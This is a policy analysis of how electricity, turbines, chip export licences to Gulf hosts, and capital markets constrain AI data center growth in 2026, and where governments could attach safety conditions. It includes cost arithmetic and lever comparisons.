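Generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power, can bring a data center online a year or more sooner than waiting for the grid. About 30 percent of planned American data centers expect to do this, according to a Cleanview analysis that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The equipment usually takes one to two years to buy and install. On-site power costs more than grid power and becomes difficult at the scale of several gigawatts, where a single breakdown can affect a very large site. Most operators therefore see it as a temporary source until they get a grid connection.

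FERC has also reduced one of the financial attractions of on-site generation. Customers in PJM could previously subtract any amount of it from the demand on which they paid transmission charges. FERC has accepted a 50 MW limit on this deduction, not counting backup power, according to the National Law Review. The limit does not apply to sites with no grid connection.

A developer that generates its own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection still has to wait for turbines. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large turbines. GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028, and analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that delivery of turbines of about 50 MW or more now takes two to three years or longer. Doubling turbine prices would add $168 million to the cost of a 100 MW site, less than a third of what a year's delay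 would cost, so higher prices won't shorten the wait much.

It would still be hard to use turbine makers as a lever over AI. Small turbines and gas engines are available sooner and from many suppliers. Turbine makers also serve ordinary power plants, so a cut in their output would raise electricity prices and leave the grid with less power. Since GE Vernova has sold its output through 2028, a ban on new data center orders would hardly affect its deliveries until 2029. To act sooner, a government would have to take turbines from customers who have already ordered them. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put some buyers ahead of others, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that using it this way could misfire in such a fast-moving industry.

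### Whether to attach safety conditions to power

None of the rules above concerns the safety of AI models. A state could, for instance, require any company training a frontier model at a large new site to submit to outside testing first. This approach is attractive because a data center can't be smuggled. A 100 MW site can hold about 40,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, over 100 times the number a Chinese company can rent under the November export rule before the data center needs a license. The site takes about two years to build, people nearby know about it, and its owner needs several public approvals before it opens. Each year of delay also costs the owner hundreds of millions of dollars, so officials could secure compliance without large fines.

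The first serious objection is legal. Utilities must serve customers without unreasonable discrimination, and their regulators can act only for the purposes set by statute. FERC objected when PJM wanted to treat large new customers differently to protect reliability, which is PJM's central job. A utility that refused service because it disliked a customer's AI models would have a much weaker case. A county board that cited AI risk in a zoning decision would probably face the same problem.

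These bodies also lack expertise in AI. A utility engineer can judge whether a substation will overload but not whether a model could help someone build a weapon. To a utility, a data center training a frontier model looks much like one running payroll or answering customers' questions, though its pattern of power use may give some clues. Power rules therefore tend to affect all data centers alike. The customer that signs the service agreement is also often a landlord rather than the AI developer. In Abilene, OpenAI uses a site that other companies built and operate, so a condition on the landlord would not automatically reach OpenAI.

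Developers can also go elsewhere. They already choose friendly states over hostile ones, and in the Carnegie model a one-year delay drops the United States from second to fifth among ten countries. If a strict condition sent a frontier training site to the Gulf, the state that imposed it would lose its influence over the site, and the federal government might lose some too. This is the strongest objection for a government that cares mainly about safety, because the training would still happen.

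Legislation can solve some of these problems. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that barred new nuclear plants until the state found that there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the court accepted California's argument that its concern was the economic risk of building plants with nowhere to put the spent fuel. A state legislature can therefore make new electrical infrastructure wait on a condition that its utilities could not impose themselves. Congress has not reserved AI safety to the federal government as it did nuclear safety, so states have more room to act for now, but a federal AI law could change that.

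A condition would be most likely to survive in court, and to do some good, if the legislature wrote it into a statute and kept the utility's part small:

- It would apply to new sites above a fixed size, such as 100 MW, on the same terms for every applicant.
- The applicant would have to show that any developer training a frontier model at the site had met its duties under a separate AI law. California, for example, already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.
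- A body with AI expertise would issue the certificate, and the utility would only check that it existed.
- The landlord would have to write the same duty into its leases.
- An applicant without a certificate would still get ordinary service but would lose its place in any fast lane.

The fast lane matters most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues already recommend quicker reviews for data centers that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and a state could add safety testing to the list. It would then be offering a benefit that it has no duty to provide, which is much easier to defend than refusing service. The Carnegie figures also give a rough limit on what it can ask in return:

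most a developer will accept = months saved compared with its next-best site × about $50 million per 100 MW

If the fast lane saves three months, a 1 GW site gains roughly $1.5 billion in rent. An outside evaluation of a model costs a tiny fraction of that, so a developer would have good reason to agree to one. A condition on fast-lane access can therefore get developers to accept testing, disclosure and perhaps better security, but not a pause in training more capable models, which would cost them far more than $1.5 billion.

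The fast lane also loses its value if the state can't deliver power faster. A developer with its own turbines needs no help from the utility, so the state would have to attach the condition to the air permit or the zoning approval. Air agencies have less freedom to bargain because they must generally grant a permit to a plant that meets the emission limits.

Conditions on new connections also leave a gap because they don't cover existing data centers. Equipment that grid operators are starting to require could partly close it. FERC wants large customers to install devices that let the utility disconnect them remotely, and Texas requires something similar. Officials could in principle use these devices to shut down a site where an AI system was out of control. They would need clear legal authority, a way to confirm the emergency quickly, and a plan for the hospitals and banks that share the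 building. Even then, a site with its own turbines could keep running after the utility disconnected it.

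## Trading chip access for energy: bargains with host countries

A developer that can't get power in Virginia or Ohio can look for it abroad. Several governments offer quick access to power, cheap land and often money, but they need American permission to import advanced AI chips in large numbers. The United States attaches conditions to these export licences. It can do so much more easily than a utility can attach conditions to a grid connection, because export law lets officials refuse a shipment on national security grounds.

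### When the exchange pays

As with sales to China, sending chips abroad reduces US compute unless the chips would have sat idle at home, and it adds compute abroad only if the buyer has spare power. The exchange therefore makes sense when power limits compute at home and chips limit it abroad. Amazon's position in late 2026 fits this description, but Google's probably doesn't.

The United States also cares who runs the exported chips, since an American company can use a data center in Abu Dhabi almost as well as one in Texas:

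change in American-run compute = chips sent × (share that American companies run abroad − share that would otherwise have run at home)

Suppose the United States sends 1 GW of chips to a host with plenty of power, and American companies run 80 percent of them there. The companies gain 0.8 GW if all the chips would otherwise have sat in warehouses, but lose 0.2 GW if all of them would have run at home. If half would have run at home, they gain 0.3 GW. A host that insists on running most of the chips itself is therefore a poor partner unless the chips would otherwise have sat unused.

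Gulf governments can also supply capital, the third input. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. A company short of both power and money has more reason to accept the host's terms.

### The Gulf agreements

The main case began in May 2025, when the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's tour of the Gulf. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the project. G42's Saudi counterpart is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

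No single public document sets out either bargain. The best sources are a US rule from July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), and two news articles: *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) and *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The table also draws on White House statements and Reuters reporting from 2025.

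| Term | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 GW, starting with Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion | 500 MW with xAI, and possibly several gigawatts in all |
| Chips authorized in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Rule since July 2026 | No licence needed for listed buyers | Licence still needed |
| Share for American companies | About four fifths, according to reports of a draft | 50 of the 84 MW that Humain added in October 2026 |
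| Investment in the United States | Data centers at least as large as those in the Emirates | A general pledge of almost $1 trillion |
| Ties to China | The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties | Less is public |

Washington authorized few chips in 2025 compared with the plans, so it still had many more to offer. Humain's October expansion covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, or 3.1 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other overhead. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 110 MW, just over half of the first 200 MW phase of Stargate UAE. The 600,000 chips Humain says it wants would need almost 1.9 GW.

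In July 2026 the United States agreed to let Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register. The exemption also covers G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Other Emirati buyers still need a licence or a place on the list of exempt companies. The Commerce Department also promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

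G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or the Department decides otherwise. The rule doesn't define what makes a company American. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to an American company or setting up a new American entity, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). An American parent would give US courts and regulators a company to hold responsible, but the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law.

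Critics worry that Chinese companies could end up renting the capacity (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). The exemption doesn't permit this, because it leaves in place the export rules on forbidden users and uses, including the Commerce Department's November limit on remote access. G42 would need a licence to rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company. The remaining danger is a tenant that hides its owner, and Megaspeed's case shows that this is hard to rule out.

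The rule's stated reasons also go well beyond AI, including Emirati help during the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. A bargain this broad gives officials reasons to overlook a broken chip condition, because enforcing it could put the other benefits at risk. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the favorable treatment of MGX, which had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance (ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). Whatever the motive for that treatment, an exporter or host that suspects politics decides approvals has less reason to take the written conditions seriously.

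### Speed, and what war does to it

The Emirates' strongest selling point is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from a project's approval to its first running chips:

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments. But the American figure is an average of 18 months for sites with their own generators and 30 for sites that wait for the grid, so an American site with its own gas supply can be ready sooner than the typical Emirati one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only low to moderate confidence in their estimates outside the United States, so the two-month gap between the Emirates and the United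 States means little. The 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is much more convincing.

Their ranking by financial value puts the Emirates first and the United States second. The Emirati lead is only 3.5 percent of a data center's lifetime value, so the order changes easily.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| American projects take nine months less | The United States moves to first |
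| American projects take a year longer | The United States falls to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India |
| Indian projects take a year less | India rises from fifth to second |
| Short Gulf war: six-month delay, building costs up 10 percent | The Emirates fall 1.7 percent behind the United States |
| Long Gulf war: one-year delay, building costs up 20 percent | The Emirates fall to sixth, 7.8 percent behind |

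The war scenarios also add annual insurance premiums of 0.5 and 1 percent of the investment. War did begin in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

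Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting started, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, it is five to ten times the premium in their scenarios. At that rate, full cover for the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster would cost $1.5 billion a year, which would use up the Emirates' whole cost advantage over the United States in less than three years. Operators probably insure only part of a site, insurers have cut the amounts they will cover, and prices may have eased since the first weeks of the war. Even so, the premiums in the scenarios look too low.

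Emirati officials are revising the 5 GW plan, six people told Reuters. Four of them said the single campus will probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, underground buildings and, according to two people, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and Nvidia says its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

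Spreading out the sites would make each attack less damaging but would also make it harder to train one large model across them. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and satellites can't see much of a data center inside a mountain.

The host's spare power is limited too. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Once the country has used up its spare power, it will have to build new plants before more American chips can add compute.

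### France, which needs no licence

France wants the same data centers, but American officials don't enforce the licence requirement for it, so a French site can order chips from Nvidia without their permission.

The French government competes mainly on speed. It has identified 12 sites where land permits are already settled, and four sites near power stations that could connect to the grid almost immediately. It has also announced €109 billion of investment commitments. Some of that money comes from the Gulf investor MGX, which is backing a joint venture worth more than $30 billion to build a data center in France.

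Washington formally gets less from this arrangement because there is no licence to which it can attach conditions. It also needs fewer conditions, because France is a treaty ally with its own export controls and is much less likely than the Gulf states to be bombed by Iran. Hosts with weaker security ties to the United States have to accept more conditions to get the same chips, which is one reason the Gulf terms are so elaborate.

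India is slow to approve data centers and instead offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday. The holiday could save a 100 MW data center more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's delay costs one in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think faster approvals would be a cheaper way to attract the same companies.

Two American programs could extend the exchange to more host countries. The AI exports program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and services abroad. Pax Silica, a coalition led by the State Department, aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centers. The Emirates joined it in January 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step but say officials have given few signs of how it will work. They would prefer a coalition of democracies, because they see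 Gulf governments as too close to Beijing and too interested in using AI for surveillance, but many of those democracies build slowly.

### Who holds power, and when

Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied foreign investment in mining and oil, described in 1971 how a host country's bargaining position improves once a company has invested in a project it can't easily move. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. It also applies to data centers, with a difference at the end.

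The chip supplier is in the stronger position before delivery. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data center, and without them the host can't use its building and power connection for computing. Huawei can't supply the host instead, since it makes too few chips even for China.

Once the chips are running, the host has the stronger bargaining position. It can raise taxes, require local partners, restrict where data goes, cut off the electricity or, in the extreme case, seize the building. The American company can't easily move a gigawatt of equipment, and it may have promised the capacity to customers. If OpenAI used all of Stargate UAE's planned 1 GW, losing the site would remove capacity equal to a fifth of the 5 GW that Patel expected OpenAI to have by the end of 2026.

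The supplier's position improves again as the equipment ages. Companies replace AI chips every three to six years, and the host needs new chips to stay competitive. It also needs better models, which developers update far more often. A host that seized a data center would get the processors but might lose the software updates, repairs and models that made them valuable. It could still run models that anyone can download, so the threat of losing access is strongest against a host that wants the best systems.

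The supplier can keep more of its early advantage by delivering the chips in stages. Suppose a 1 GW site needs $35 billion of chips, which lose their value evenly over four years. If they all arrive at once, the host has $35 billion of chips within its reach on the first day and expects nothing more for four years. If a quarter arrives each year, the chips in place are never worth more than about $22 billion, and the host always has another $8.75 billion delivery to lose.

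Staging chip deliveries is expensive if the site is ready for all the chips at once. At a one-gigawatt site, holding back a quarter of the chips for one year, a quarter for two and a quarter for three delays 1.5 gigawatt-years of compute, which would cost about $8 billion at the Carnegie rate for delay. But large sites open in phases anyway. If each delivery follows the completion of a phase, staging costs almost nothing and also prevents the host from stockpiling chips.

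The July rule gave up much of this advantage with the ten listed companies and the Emirati government, which can order as many chips as they can pay for. Only G42 and Core42 face a deadline. Washington has the least control over chips that the Emirati government itself buys, because no American operator could withdraw staff or models.

### Could hosts act together like oil exporters?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would probably be enough to do real harm, if the hosts could credibly take it offline. In 1973, Arab producers removed roughly 7 percent of the world's oil, and the price about quadrupled. Compute is sold out much as oil was, so customers who lost some could not quickly buy it elsewhere. Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use more than 100 GW by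 2030, and the Emirati campus alone would account for about 5 percent of that.

The main reply is that the hosts don't control the supply of advanced chips, which are the scarce input. Saudi Arabia needs no one's approval for its oil, but it has to import every advanced chip. If hosts shut down their data centers to extract better terms, the United States could send the next generation of chips somewhere else, and companies would be wary of building there again. Idle chips also lose value, unlike oil left in the ground. At $35 billion per gigawatt, a gigawatt of idle chips loses about $24 million a day, and G42 would bear that loss on any chips it owned.

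Hosts also compete with each other. An exporter with unusually cheap oil is hard to replace, but a developer could choose Finland, Canada or India over the Emirates for its next site because they are close to it in the Carnegie ranking. Together, the Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States.

A lasting cartel looks unlikely, but a one-time threat during a crisis looks plausible. A host that cares more about a war or a sanctions dispute than about its next chip delivery might cut off the power even at a large loss. Withholding chips in response would also be less effective if Huawei could export enough of its own, which is very unlikely before 2029 on current forecasts. American companies can limit the danger by keeping only a small share of their compute in any one region.

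### Conditions worth asking for

A licence condition is useful only if someone can tell when the host breaks it and can still withhold something the host wants. The following list assumes that the supplier cares about diversion, dependence and safety:

| Condition | What it guards against | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter shows that the chips would otherwise wait for power | Exports that take compute from home | American sites with power wait longer for the same chips |
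| Deliveries match working power | Stockpiling and diversion | The host has more chips than its sites can run |
| Inspections at short notice, at every site | Missing chips and hidden tenants | The host postpones visits or closes off some halls |
| Chips report their location | Diversion between inspections | Chips go silent in groups |
| Operators report tenants and their ultimate owners | Hidden use by Chinese companies | Large contracts go to new firms with unclear owners |
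| American operators run a minimum share and control access to their models | Dependence and theft | The host asks for passwords, keys or a larger share |
| Developers' safety duties at home also apply at the site | Training abroad to avoid testing | A developer moves a training run just before a rule takes effect |
| A breach stops the next delivery | Promises without consequences | Officials extend deadlines and get nothing in return |

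The second condition is the easiest to check. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE can run about 64,000 GB300s. If G42 and its partners had imported 100,000 for the site while only that phase was running, inspectors should ask to see the other 36,000. Chips may arrive some months early for good reasons, but the surplus should disappear as each phase opens.

Location checks would help between inspections. The Chip Security Act, which some lawmakers want to add to this year's defense legislation, would require location checks. A legal requirement alone wouldn't make them reliable, because someone with physical control of a chip has time to tamper with it. The checks would therefore work better combined with inspections.

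A state that makes safety testing a condition of a grid connection risks sending the developer to the Gulf. If the federal government put the same condition on the chips, the developer would face it in either place. None of the published Gulf terms includes such a condition. The July rule cleared eight American companies, several of which train frontier models, without requiring any testing. Adding the requirement now would be harder than including it at the start would have been.

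Washington has a better opportunity with G42, whose exemption ends on April 6, 2027. By then Stargate UAE should have running chips and a half-built site that needs more, so G42 will have a strong reason to agree to inspections, tenant reports and safety testing in exchange for an extension. If the Commerce Department renews the exemption only because G42 has changed its shareholders, it will lose its best remaining chance to get those commitments.

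## Capital as a lever: revenue, investors and lenders

When an official puts a condition on a chip shipment or a grid connection, it affects only that shipment or site. Lenders and shareholders pay for chips, power and buildings together, and one fund may help finance data centers in both Texas and Abu Dhabi. If they stop paying, scaling slows everywhere they invest. But they usually have little say in which models a data center trains.

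### Who pays

Until this year, the largest cloud companies paid for most of their data centers out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests any. Epoch AI fitted trends to the company filings of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to early 2026. Capital spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent, so the two lines would cross around the third quarter of 2026. The date differs by company:

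| Company | When capital spending passes operating cash flow, on trend |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Already has |
| Amazon | Around the middle of 2026 |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 |

These are simple extrapolations, but analysts' forecasts now agree with them. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) describes a December 2 report from S&P Global Market Intelligence. Analysts expect the five large cloud companies to spend more than their entire operating cash flow in fiscal years 2026 to 2028, and their net debt to double by 2028. All five are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its life, while the companies pay for it at the start.

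The companies fill the gap with outside capital. The venture investor Tunguz calculates that their bond sales averaged $20 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, rose to $96 billion in 2025 and would reach $159 billion in 2026. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Gulf sovereign funds invest in both the labs and the data centers.

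Suppliers also finance their customers. Amazon and Google have each bought stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, a cloud company that owns part of it loses both value on its stake and revenue from computing.

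### Why investors pay in steps

Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors would rather pay for roughly ten times more compute, see what it earns, and then decide about the next tenfold increase.

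They learn little about the returns until the chips are running and customers are paying. A longer wait for a power plant or a chip factory therefore delays the next investment as well as the current project:

yearly growth = step size ^ (1 ÷ years per step)

A tenfold increase every three years is growth of about 2.2 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found for OpenAI's compute. If each tenfold increase takes four years, growth falls to 1.8 times a year. A permitting office that adds a year to construction can therefore slow investment without any financial rule.

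Epoch AI accepts that investors might not have to wait if they learned to predict revenue from benchmarks, or if a government paid for a huge expansion up front. A lab could also keep its largest training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its compute. So a shortage of money might take a while to affect frontier models.

Anthropic has committed to buying computing power before seeing the returns. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion of computing including chip leases. It must pay for much of this even if its customers use little. As of June, those customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave with little or no notice.

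### What a 1 GW site has to earn

Investors in a data center have to expect enough revenue to cover its yearly cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion to build, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A separate Epoch AI cost model converts these costs into yearly payments using a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment that repays one dollar with interest over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for the facility, which lasts longer.

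1. Computing hardware: $30 billion × 0.24 = $7.2 billion a year.
2. Everything else: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion.
3. Electricity: 1 GW of servers, 14 percent more for cooling and other overhead, running at 71 percent of capacity for 8,760 hours at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, comes to $0.6 billion.

The site must earn about $9.6 billion a year before maintenance, staff and taxes. Epoch AI's model gives $8.5 billion with those included, so it presumably assumes cheaper equipment. The largest uncertainty is how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI's figure rises to $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The newest chips also cost more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* quotes server prices and power bills from Foxconn's chairman, which bring the total to about $11 billion by the same method.

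Doubling the interest rate from 6 to 12 percent raises the revenue the site needs by only about a fifth. If the owner pays off the servers over five years and the rest of the site over 15, the site costs about $9.2 billion a year at 6 percent and about $11 billion at 12 percent. Lenders have more influence when they refuse to lend than when they raise rates.

Customers have more influence than either. In the Carnegie model, 5 percent more revenue raises a site's lifetime value by 8.5 percent, because the chips and the building cost the same whatever customers pay. A shortfall presumably lowers the value in the same proportion, so revenue would have to fall about 59 percent below forecast to wipe it out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt. A 59 percent fall would leave about $10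 billion, close to the cost worked out above. The match is partly luck, since rents in their model decline over time, but it suggests that new data centers have a wide margin at today's prices.

An AI lab that rents the site has less room, because most of its compute doesn't serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models, against $16.28 billion of revenue. Revenue from the fifth of its compute that served customers had to pay for the rest. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars per dollar spent on computing infrastructure, but these figures give only about $1.35. The company's ratio must leave out some research costs or cover a different period.

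Money binds when investors stop believing that revenue will cover the next step:

capital ceiling in GW = expected yearly revenue available for compute ÷ yearly cost per GW

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. If Anthropic spends the same share on compute as in the first half, about 75%, it has $50 billion a year for compute. At $9.6 billion per gigawatt, that pays for 5.2 GW, about what Patel expected it to have by the end of the year. Cloud companies charge more than cost, so the money would actually buy less than that. Further growth therefore depends on next year's revenue, or on the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had on hand before its share sale.

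### Money in late 2026

In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the largest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion this year. By the end of October, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were forecasting $720 billion to $740 billion among the four of them (EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026)). If all of that went into data centers like the one above, the four companies would need to earn about $150 billion more each year to pay for 2026 alone. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion this year and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

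On November 19, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, worth about $81 billion at $83 a share. The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) gives $93.5 billion, which matches the base offering plus 15 percent more shares. The prospectus also allowed existing shareholders to sell, so Anthropic may not have received all the proceeds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50. They fell below the offer price within a week but had recovered to about 45 percent above it by December 4, according to Fortune.

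Anthropic raised the money while AI shares were falling. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 2.58 percent on one day in late October after companies reported heavy capital spending (The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026)). It fell more than 3.5 percent on October 30, when investors again worried that the spending would not pay off (Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026)).

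The worst day was November 5. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects it to the elections two days earlier, when voters rejected data centers. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) also cites worries about financing, construction delays and returns. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US data center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Local opposition to data centers, which officials usually treat as a matter of land and power, had made it more expensive to finance chips.

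Even so, the big cloud companies did not cut back. After they reported their results in October, analysts raised their 2026 to 2028 forecasts for the five companies by $189 billion for capital spending but only $102 billion for operating cash flow. The S&P report in December put their spending from 2026 to 2030 at $5.8 trillion, up from $5.3 trillion in August. Money is probably not yet the binding input for Microsoft or Alphabet, but it is much closer to binding for CoreWeave and perhaps for Oracle, which have to borrow.

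### The financial levers

| Lever | Who holds it | How directly it reaches frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Securities disclosure | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors who sue over misleading statements | Can bring training decisions into the open, but can't stop a run |
| Liability and insurance | Legislatures, courts and insurers | Indirectly, mostly through decisions to release a model |
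| Bank and credit rules | Central banks and bank supervisors | Hardly at all, since a loan for a data center doesn't specify what it will train |
| Limits on foreign investment | The US Treasury and its counterparts abroad | Directly if the rule names a training threshold, otherwise weakly |
| Public loans and guarantees | Energy departments, export credit agencies and legislatures | Directly if the borrower accepts a condition, but only for borrowers that need the money |
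| Procurement | Government agencies, and large companies as customers | Indirectly, through revenue |
| Shareholder pressure | Founders, funds and business partners | Potentially very directly, but founders often control the votes |

Disclosure has already revealed information that was hard to get before. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft, and that safety measures may slow its revenue growth (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). A company that misleads investors about such things can be sued. But these duties apply mainly to companies that sell securities to the public, and in September Altman called a listing for OpenAI "ill-advised" (Randall, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells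 for civilization*, 2026).

The financial rule that comes closest to regulating AI training is a US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025. It barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Financial rules can therefore include training thresholds, but applying one requires knowing how much compute a company used, and an investor may learn that only after investing.

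Bank supervisors have more power over lenders than over AI models. US law generally stops a national bank from lending more than 15 percent of its capital to one borrower without special collateral, and supervisors could require banks to hold more capital against data center loans. Borrowers could then turn to bond buyers and private-credit funds, which those rules don't cover. Supervisors also lack a full picture of the debt. Mark Habib, an S&P Global Ratings executive, warned in October that the largest cloud companies may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026)).

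A public lender can attach almost any lawful condition to its money, including safety testing, but the companies training frontier models rarely need public money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments against subsidizing such a lucrative industry, and a loan to a power company gives the lender little influence over the AI developer that buys the electricity. Public loans would give governments more influence in a credit crisis, when private lenders withdraw and labs ask for help.

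Customers could act faster. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from business customers who pay for what they use. If a few large customers made outside testing a condition of buying, Anthropic would notice within weeks. A single government agency has much less influence on Anthropic, because most of its revenue comes from elsewhere.

Shareholders have little formal power at Anthropic. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust of financially disinterested members elects the majority of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside shareholders need at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year before they can sue to enforce the trust agreement. These rules protect the company from investors who want it to spend less on safety, but also from those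 who want it to spend more. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes new shares less valuable for raising money and paying staff.

### Whether a squeeze makes labs safer

A general shortage of money would slow AI without any agreement between governments. It would have a wider reach than any rule on chips or power, because it would affect American companies' sites at home and abroad, and a developer couldn't escape it by moving to another state or generating its own power.

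But a squeeze on capital affects labs whether or not they test their models carefully, and it affects a hospital's computing as well as frontier training runs. It can also end without warning. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on November 23, after Nvidia's Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, AI infrastructure shares surged and the Nasdaq 100 rose more than 5 percent. A government that relied on nervous investors to slow AI down would have lost much of that restraint that day.

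When money is short, what a lab cuts matters more for safety than how much it cuts. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. A lab that believes this will protect frontier research for as long as it can, even though research on new models takes four fifths of Anthropic's computing bill and brings in no immediate revenue. Safety work and long testing periods also cost money and delay sales, and they are easier to shorten.

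As a test, Sharma suggests that before a company approves a launch, it ask its finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic spent about $6 billion on computing per 90 days in the first half of the year, less than a twentieth of the cash it held before the share sale. It could afford the delay, although its commitments are growing quickly. A lab with three months of cash could not, and would be tempted to release the model and fix it later. Well-funded labs are therefore better able to pause, but also to train larger models.

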